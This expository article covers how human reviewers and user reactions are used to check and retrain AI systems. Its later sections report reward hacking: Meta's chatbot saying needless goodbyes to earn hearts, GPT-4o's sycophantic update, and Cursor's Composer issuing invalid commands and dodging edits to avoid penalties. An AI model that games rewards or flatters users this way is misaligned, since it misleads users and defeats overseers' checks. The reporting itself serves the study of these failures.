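Whether to hide the outcome from the reviewer depends on what the label is for. If a model predicts whether a patient has a clot, the later scan is the best available label, and hiding it would make the data worse. If the model recommends whether to order a scan, the label should reflect what was sensible given the information at the time, so the reviewer should judge the recommendation before learning the result. If the outcome can't be hidden, Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions*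 suggests giving reviewers specific questions about the steps taken in the case.

### Missing rare errors

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task that resembles baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer's c, measured on a test full of errors, may therefore be too high for daily work.

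Having an AI filter cases first may do little to make cancer less rare among those a reviewer sees. Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of people screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Even if an AI removed half of the people screened without missing a cancer, the rate among the rest would rise only to 0.8%.

Follow-up experiments in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, not worse at seeing them. This also reduces false alarms, so a reviewer's c and f tend to fall together. Several attempts to change this habit failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again. Organisations could use similar sessions to prepare reviewers for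 a random audit.

Reviewers also overlook what they are not looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched a lung scan for nodules. About 83% did not notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. A checklist of known errors could narrow reviewers' attention in the same way, so it helps to have some reviewers read cases without one.

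### Missing context, haste and fatigue

A reviewer needs the relevant facts to judge a decision well. Someone who reads the NVIDIA assistant's reply to the vacation question, but doesn't see which module it searched, cannot tell that the router was at fault. Reviewers can also lose context when the review is delayed, and Airbnb has compared immediate and delayed review in its support system.

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the AI lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They concluded that people with the AI probably did better partly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Reviewers' advantage in knowledge shrinks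 as models answer more questions correctly, but an operator who can phone the customer or examine the patient still has an advantage.

Haste is easier to detect. One of the 21 students in the tweet study spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion, while all the others took at least seven seconds. Beck and colleagues removed that student's labels. An organisation that records the time spent on each verdict could also find and discard hasty ones, although reviewers who take longer may still be careless.

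A tired reviewer may work at normal speed, so review times may not reveal fatigue. Spreading cases with known answers across a shift would show whether accuracy drops towards the end. A systematic review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that automation bias gets worse under mental load, which is a reason to limit how many cases people review at once.

### Incentives and fear of blame

Reviewers also respond to the consequences they will face for a verdict. Taiwan's public health insurer pays doctors to check other doctors' claims and refuse payment for unnecessary treatment. The reviewers used to be anonymous. In a trial that began in 2016, they had to reveal their names to the hospitals whose claims they cut.

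In *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, Wang, Chien and colleagues (2022) had named reviewers judge 1,457 claims that anonymous reviewers had already judged. The anonymous reviewers had cut payment in 33.6% of cases, and the named reviewers in 13.7%. Senior doctors then assessed the quality of both sets of verdicts on 695 of the claims.

| | Anonymous | Named |
|---|---|---|
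| Too harsh | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| Too lenient | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| All inappropriate verdicts | 15.1% | 15.4% |

The overall error rate barely changed, but most errors were now too lenient rather than too harsh. An organisation that tracked only reviewers' accuracy would have missed this shift, and a model trained on the verdicts would have learned to be too lenient. Some of the change may have other causes, because the named reviewers came from specialties that had volunteered for the trial and were not all the same people as the anonymous reviewers.

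Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But accountability can also put pressure on reviewers, as it did in Taiwan, where they were accountable to the people who lost money from their verdicts. An organisation can avoid that pressure by checking reviewers' accuracy while keeping their names from anyone with a stake in the result. Operators who review an AI they also work with need similar protection if a verdict could expose their own mistakes or a colleague's.

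### When experience makes a reviewer reliable

Years in a job do not guarantee good judgement. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, set out to reconcile their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that expert intuition requires an environment regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen, and a person who has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

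Nurses who recognise early signs of infection in newborns can meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks usually cannot, because prices are too unpredictable for them to learn much from practice. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

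Some operators meet these conditions better than others. A fraud investigator who phones the cardholder soon learns whether a suspicion was right, but may never hear about a fraud they chose not to investigate. A content moderator may apply a rule for months without learning how the people who wrote it would have decided the same cases. The moderator will become faster and more consistent with practice, but not necessarily more accurate.

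Expertise is also narrow. A reviewer who is good at recognising stolen cards may be poor at recognising a new kind of scam, so an organisation should measure c and f separately for each important type of case.

### Can people judge the long logs of AI agents?

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, such as rewriting a piece of software. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this activity can be too extensive and complex for people to follow. The evidence about one decision may be scattered across messages, files and test results.

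Some of their examples show why checking the final result is not enough. They altered software so that it still passed its existing tests but no longer met its specification. In one case, a program that should have counted only exact matches also counted answers with a similar meaning. A reviewer who saw only that the tests had passed would have approved it.

People can check a specific claim about such a change. Reviewers assessed a model-written explanation of what had changed and the evidence for it for each of 500 alterations, and after two rounds of review they agreed on 468 (93.6%). But these reviewers knew where to look, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether people could find the important decisions in a long log by themselves.

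They instead tested AI monitors that pick out decisions for people to check. Organising the log into a map of actions, each linked to its evidence, helped eight models find important decisions and the evidence for them in most settings. This could split an impossible reading task into smaller ones. But people may miss errors in decisions that the monitor overlooks, so an organisation would still need people to read some randomly chosen parts of the log.

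Long logs may also increase anchoring, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Until someone measures how well people find planted errors in full-length logs, a reviewer's approval of an agent's work is weak evidence that the work was right.

### Measuring reviewers

Many organisations check reviewers by having two of them judge the same cases and counting how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when nearly all the AI's decisions are right, because two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

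κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers judge 100 decisions. Both call 90 right and 2 wrong, and they disagree on the other 8, with each calling 4 of them wrong. They agree on 92% of cases. But each says "right" 94% of the time and "wrong" 6% of the time, so they would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore only 0.29.

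A low kappa indicates a problem, such as an ambiguous rule or reviewers who differ in strictness. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, 18 physicians judged the same 20 medical reports. The most lenient physician found the argument free of gaps in 83% of the reports, and the strictest in only 22%. At least one of these two must have been wrong about many reports.

A high kappa does not show that reviewers are right. In the Strasbourg experiment, the first reader and the reviewer agreed in 1,479 readings, and both were wrong in 233 of them (16%). Anchoring can increase agreement without improving accuracy, because reviewers who copy the same AI will agree with one another.

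The tweet study shows how hard it can be to separate the two. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two people. Kappa was 0.54 among the experts, 0.48 among students working unaided and 0.78 among students who saw suggestions from the model trained on expert labels. The students' accuracy also rose, from 71% to 91%, on test tweets that the experts had already labelled. But the model had been trained on those same tweets, and 97% of its suggestions on them were correct. On expert-labelled tweets kept out of its training, a model of the same kind was right only 68% of the time. The test therefore provides little evidence about how students handled wrong suggestions.

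A better way to measure reviewers is to seed their work with cases whose answers are known. Beck and colleagues hid 30 such tweets among every 100. Estimating both c and f requires seeded cases where the AI was wrong and others where it was right. The answers should come from later outcomes or careful independent checks, and reviewers should not be able to recognise the test cases.

Showing that f is very low takes many cases. For an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the limit given above is 0.6%. To be 95% confident that f is below that limit, an organisation would need the reviewer to judge about 500 correct decisions without overturning any.

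Measuring c and f also makes a random audit more accurate. If reviewers call a share d of the audited decisions wrong, the AI's true error rate is:

e = (d − f) / (c − f)

In the earlier example of unflagged decisions, a reviewer with a c of 60% and an f of 5% would call 7.2% of the decisions wrong. The formula corrects this to the true rate of 4%. Without it, the organisation would believe its AI made almost twice as many errors as it did.

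### Combining several reviewers

A majority vote of several reviewers can be more accurate than one reviewer if they make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4%. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

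Majority voting lowers accuracy on cases that most reviewers get wrong. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time on a confusing type of case, the majority of three independent reviewers is right 35.2% of the time.

Requiring two reviewers to agree before overturning a decision can also protect correct decisions. Taiwan's named-review scheme allowed a payment cut only if two reviewers agreed on it. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and each reviewer overturns 60% of its wrong decisions (c) and 3% of its correct ones (f). With one reviewer, the label error would rise to about 3.4%. If a label changed only when two independent reviewers both overturned the decision, c would fall to 36% and f to 0.09%. The label error would then be about 0.7%, lower than the AI's own 1%.

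A simple majority gives every reviewer the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that estimates each reviewer's reliability without knowing any of the true answers. It works as follows:

1. Make a first guess at each case's answer from the votes. If two of three reviewers say an AI decision was wrong, start with a probability of two-thirds that it was.
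2. Treat those probabilities as provisionally correct and estimate each reviewer's error rates. For a yes/no task, these are how often the reviewer says "wrong" when the decision was wrong and how often they say it when the decision was right. Also estimate how common wrong decisions are overall.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer. A verdict from an accurate reviewer now counts for more.
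4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.
5. Use the most probable answer as the label, or keep the probability itself so that training can give uncertain cases less weight.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that the true answer is k, given the verdicts v₁, v₂ and so on, is proportional to:

P(k) × P(v₁ | k) × P(v₂ | k) × …

For example, suppose half of the decisions under review are wrong. Reviewer A says "wrong" for 90% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, while B and C each say it for 60% of wrong decisions and 40% of right ones. If A says a decision was wrong and B and C say it was right, the odds that it was wrong are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1. That is an 80% probability, so the method accepts A's verdict. If only 10% of the decisions were wrong, the same verdicts would give a 31% probability that this one was wrong, and the method would accept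 B and C's verdict.

The multiplication assumes that, for a given true answer, reviewers make errors independently. If B and C learned the same mistaken rule, the method may treat their agreement as evidence of skill and rate A as unreliable. The method also needs enough cases reviewed by several people. Including seeded cases and holding their known answers constant in every round provides some evidence that does not depend on agreement.

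### Telling reviewers how they did

Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that reviewers need feedback on their own verdicts to improve, but few studies have tested this on people who review AI decisions. Some of the better evidence that feedback can change how people search for rare errors comes from the practice sessions in the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Those sessions gave participants the true answer for each image, but many organisations can give reviewers true answers only for seeded cases.

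*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that gives faster feedback on work whose answers nobody knows in advance. A language model checks data workers' submissions against the written instructions and points out possible mistakes within seconds. During a month in production, workers accepted and fixed 82% of the errors it flagged. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that interface changes and workers' growing experience may have contributed.

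Workers' acceptance of the flags does not prove that the flags were correct either. On an artificial test, only about 40% of the system's flags for subjective rules, such as keeping a professional tone, were correct. The mix of flags in production may have been quite different, but workers may still have anchored on the system's criticism and changed work that was already good.

Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, compared people who did and did not receive feedback while controlling a robot remotely. When passing an object between the robot's hands, the one operator who received feedback after every attempt succeeded 87% of the time, while the two without feedback succeeded 67% and 53%. With three operators, the difference could easily reflect individual ability. The operators were also demonstrating a task rather than judging an AI's decisions.

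Feedback is useful only if it shows reviewers whether their verdicts were correct. Reviewers scored on agreement with colleagues will learn to predict their colleagues' verdicts, and those scored on agreement with the AI will learn to approve its decisions. In both cases, their scores would rise as they learned to conform, even if they caught fewer errors.

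## Learning from the reactions of ordinary users

Many users show what they think of an AI's answers without being asked to review them. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add an emoji, accept or ignore a suggested line of code, or write back to complain. A popular product can collect these reactions at almost no cost, and in far greater numbers than the verdicts any review team could produce.

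### Turning reactions into a training signal

The most direct method is to score each reaction and train the model to behave in ways that score well. This requires a steady flow of reactions to the model's latest behaviour. If reactions are rare or slow to arrive, a company can instead train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. The main model can then learn from predicted ratings of outputs that no user has seen.

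Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did this with its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The method had three steps:

1. Meta collected a million replies, along with up to ten earlier turns of each conversation. It labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Hearts are so rare that Meta deliberately raised their share of the training data to 10%.
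2. It trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to estimate p, the probability that a reply would receive a heart.
3. It had the chatbot write four replies to each prompt, scored them, and used the best one to update the chatbot. A penalty discouraged the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour.

In step 2, training minimises this quantity, where y is the label:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

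If the model predicted a 0.1 probability that a user would give a reply a heart, and the user did, the loss is 2.3. If it predicted 0.9, the loss is 0.1. Training reduces the loss, so it moves the predictions towards what users did.

Companies more often train reward models on comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives the replies scores r₁ and r₂, and training fits the scores to people's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula:

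P(reply 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When a user chooses between two replies to the same prompt, the choice must reflect the replies themselves. A heart on a single reply is harder to interpret, since it may reflect the user's mood or something the chatbot wrote earlier. To measure how much accuracy is lost without pairs, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and discarded one reply from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining replies was only 3% less accurate at ranking replies. But the remaining labels still came from people who had compared replies, so the test does not show that hearts are equally good labels.

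### What a reaction measures

Users give a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's replies. The other 99.9% count as 0 in training, even if the user was happy with the answer. An operator, by contrast, judges every case in the review queue, including correct and unremarkable decisions.

Users also choose when to react, so unlike in a random audit, the organisation does not know how likely each answer is to be judged. That likelihood may depend on the answer itself. At Meta, heart reactions clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a chat.

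A heart reaction is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. An operator can check a reply against a policy or a customer's record, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often doesn't know the answer. Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

Some users like answers that a company would not want to encourage. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the prompts behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. Users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. Similarly, Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on a separate reward model for safety.

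Users do have one advantage over reviewers, since they know what they wanted. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share the public's priorities. They also found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of the chatbot's replies on their first day were more likely to keep using it. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, since people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using it.

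### Hearts and needless goodbyes at Meta

Meta first checked whether its reward model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. The model scored ten versions on the same 10,000 prompts, and Meta compared the average scores with changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions. The correlation was 0.95. Even allowing for the small sample, the true correlation is probably above 0.8.

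However, Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. A reward model's score that predicts users' reactions well can become less reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise it, because the chatbot may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

Meta then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts. All three also learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta compared them in an A/B test on at least a million prompts each.

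| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain of 28% amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies, because hearts were rare to begin with. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version, and from less than 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals assume that every prompt is independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

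The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The score came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so it estimates annotators' opinions rather than users'. Users and annotators may value different things, and a warmer tone could be an improvement for someone who wants company.

The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over, which is harder to defend. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, probably because users often gave hearts as they were leaving. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said "Bye!" turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

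This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The link between hearts and goodbyes is a systematic error, so collecting more reactions would not remove it. Meta limited the damage by giving hearts less weight. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, but they did not test this.

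### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

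Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later said this was the wrong call.

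The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. A few experienced testers came closer to spotting the problem, perhaps because they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term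 feedback".

The OpenAI episode is weaker evidence against user feedback than Meta's experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. Meta varied only the weight on hearts, so it could show that changing this weight caused the extra goodbyes.

### Learning from accepted code

Coding assistants get a more practical kind of reaction, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion puts it into a working file and often finds out soon if it was wrong.

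Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model directly on these choices. The model, called Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

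0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model gets a higher reward by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is lower than that. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient method, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)]

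Here J is the average reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward. ∇ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The average (E) must cover the current version's actions, so using reactions to an older version can change the parameters in the wrong direction. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next update, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

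The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers would therefore have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Tab improved mainly by showing programmers fewer unwanted suggestions.

A higher acceptance rate can also hide a drop in how much of the code comes from suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that JetBrains, another maker of code editors, trained on accepted and rejected suggestions. Programmers had been accepting about 31% of the suggestions they saw. In A/B tests on three programming languages, the filter raised the acceptance rate by between 33% and 48%, but the share of code that came from suggestions fell by between 10% and 14%. None of these falls was statistically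 significant, but each group had only 62 to 151 users, too few to rule out a real drop.

A model can also raise its acceptance rate by offering only easy suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company sought the highest possible acceptance rate for the original version of its Copilot assistant, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub then also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. That measure is harder to raise with trivial suggestions, and it accounts for code that programmers accept and then delete.

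### Why programmers reject good suggestions

Acceptance of AI code suggestions depends partly on the programmer. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted more in the past, and if more time had passed since the previous suggestion. A model trained on raw acceptances may therefore learn from the habits of the users most willing to accept suggestions.

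The way an editor displays suggestions also affects how often developers dismiss them. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in another form. Dismissals per user fell by 22%, although the model was the same. Many of the earlier dismissals evidently reflected annoyance at repetition rather than a new judgement about the code.

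For this reason, Copilot's developers use acceptances and dismissals less directly than Cursor does. When they used simple rules to select training examples from recorded outcomes, they included weak edits and excluded useful ones. They now have a language model grade each example's quality, and the same grader supplies rewards during training. They use users' reactions to correct the grader. Over 24 rounds, an AI agent compared the grader's judgements with recorded outcomes and revised the grader's instructions. This reduced wrongly rejected suggestions by 8.4% and wrongly approved ones by 1.1%, though Gong and colleagues measured the improvement on the same examples used for the revisions.

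An earlier Copilot project offers some support for the claim that new data must be high quality. When GitHub was training a model to predict a programmer's next edit, a small, carefully selected set of editing sessions produced better models than a larger, less selective one. GitHub had first tried training on pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for review. Although pull requests contain good code, the resulting model was worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show only finished changes, so the training data lacked the half-written code the model would have to work with.

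### When an agent games its users' reactions

Cursor has extended its method to Composer, an AI agent that carries out longer coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The signal is noisy, so each update needs many interactions.

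Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores during training. One was to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so these commands carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

The other trick was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

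Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people use the system. An agent that cheats on a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas a programmer trying to get work done will notice that something is wrong. This is plausible for code that fails to run but less convincing for conversation, because Meta's and OpenAI's users rewarded some of the behaviour that the companies later tried to remove.

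### Is written feedback more useful?

A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy, but a message such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" also shows how to fix the answer. Researchers disagree about how much this extra information helps.

Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of chatbot conversations: LMSYS, in which people mostly tested chatbots, and WildChat, in which they used them for everyday tasks. More than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback, most of it negative.

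To find out whether a model could learn from these complaints, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised. It wrote one set of answers using the user's complaint and another using only the original request. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. GPT-4 graded the models' answers.

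| Model and training conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four scores on MT-Bench but lowered all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the complaints to guess at wishes the user had not expressed. This may help with a vague request but hurt when the request is already detailed, as many in WildBench are.

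Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative, ignoring its content, gave mixed results. In one case, Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that written feedback is valuable and that AI judges fail to recognise the improvement it brings. They asked a large model and a small one to revise faulty answers, both with and without feedback. They had planted some of the faults, such as the name of the wrong software library, and took others from real conversations in which users had complained. An AI grader then checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

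| Faults and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted faults, small model | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test with planted faults, telling the models only that an answer was wrong raised the share of faults fixed from 86% to 90% for the large model and from 49% to 60% for the small one. A user's thumbs-down gives about the same information, if the user is right.

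Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had an AI judge choose between the two revisions without seeing the feedback. They looked at real conversations in which, according to the grader, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. In the rest, it chose the unfixed answer or declared a tie. The researchers suggest that a model that cannot detect a fault by itself also has trouble detecting when another answer has fixed it.

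If they are right, studies that rely on AI judges may underestimate the value of feedback. This may apply to the study by Liu and colleagues, who used a reward model to compare rewritten answers and GPT-4 to grade the trained models.

But the results from real conversations depend on a doubtful measure. When people checked a sample of the grader's decisions, agreement was good for planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but weak for real conversations (0.24). The judge may therefore have been right in some cases that Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted as its mistakes. The comparison also favours feedback, because the grader checked whether each revision addressed the user's complaint, and only one of the two was written with that complaint in view. The test with planted faults provides better evidence, although its feedback was always correct, unlike real users' feedback.

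The two studies also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that feedback can help a model revise the answer it refers to, but did not retrain a model to see whether its later answers improved. A correction that suits one user may be wrong for others. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model should not learn to make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed such personal requests with an AI filter, which kept only 48% of the feedback. Liu and colleagues trained on negative feedback of every kind, which may partly explain their poor results on WildBench. Neither team had people judge a model retrained on filtered feedback.

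## How errors in reviewers' labels affect the retrained model

Even careful reviewers get some verdicts wrong, so a model retrained on their verdicts will learn from some wrong labels. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are random or systematic.

### What random errors cost

Suppose reviewers mark each AI decision right or wrong, and they give the opposite of the true answer in a share h of cases, whatever the case. Take a type of decision that is truly wrong 60% of the time, so that wrong decisions outnumber right ones by 20 percentage points. If h is 20%, reviewers say "wrong" for 80% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones, which makes 56% of all the labels. The margin between the two labels is now 12 points instead of 20:

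margin in the labels = (1 − 2h) × true margin

The model has to tell this smaller margin from chance variation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Halving the margin would therefore require four times as many labels. In general:

data needed ≈ data needed with perfect labels / (1 − 2h)²

| Labels flipped (h) | Margin that remains | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
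| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

At a random error rate of 50%, the labels contain no information. At low rates, a little more data can make up for random errors. In the earlier example of an AI that was wrong 8% of the time, a reviewer who overturned too many correct decisions raised the label error from 6.0% to 8.7%. If all those errors were random, the organisation could make up for the difference with about 14% more data.

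The formula assumes that errors are independent of one another and of the case, that both kinds of flip are equally likely, and that the training method averages the labels efficiently. It is most accurate when the true answers vary among similar cases. If similar cases nearly always have the same answer, a few correct labels are enough to learn it, so random errors increase the data needed by a larger factor than the table shows.

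Reviewers are unlikely to mislabel correct and wrong decisions at the same rate. For example, a reviewer might catch 60% of wrong decisions (c), mislabelling the other 40%, and overturn 5% of correct ones (f). When the error rates differ, c − f replaces 1 − 2h. In this example c − f is 55%, so a model learning to recognise wrong decisions would need about 3.3 times as much data as it would with error-free labels.

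### Why more data does not remove systematic error

Suppose a shop's AI grants refunds for opened software, which the shop's policy forbids. One team of reviewers works from an old manual and approves every such refund. Another team knows the policy but mislabels 20% of cases by accident. The table shows the retrained model's chance of learning the wrong rule from each team's labels, assuming it adopts whichever label is more common for this type of request.

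| Refunds of this type reviewed | Random errors (20%) | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 100% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 100% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 100% |

More data also increases the model's confidence in the systematic mistake. A simple estimate of a probability from a few labels is (approvals + 1) / (cases + 2), which is 50% with no cases. With the first team's labels, the estimated probability that such a refund is right would be 67% after one case and 96% after 21.

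The overall rate of label error would not reveal the problem. If opened software accounts for 2% of all requests and the first team labels everything else correctly, it mislabels only 2% of requests, while the second team mislabels 20%. Yet with enough data, the second team's labels would produce the better model.

### Experiments with many wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a neural network still recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Some random labels were right by chance, so in every 101 labels the correct digit appeared about 11 times and each wrong digit about 10 times, a small lead that was enough for the network to reach that accuracy.

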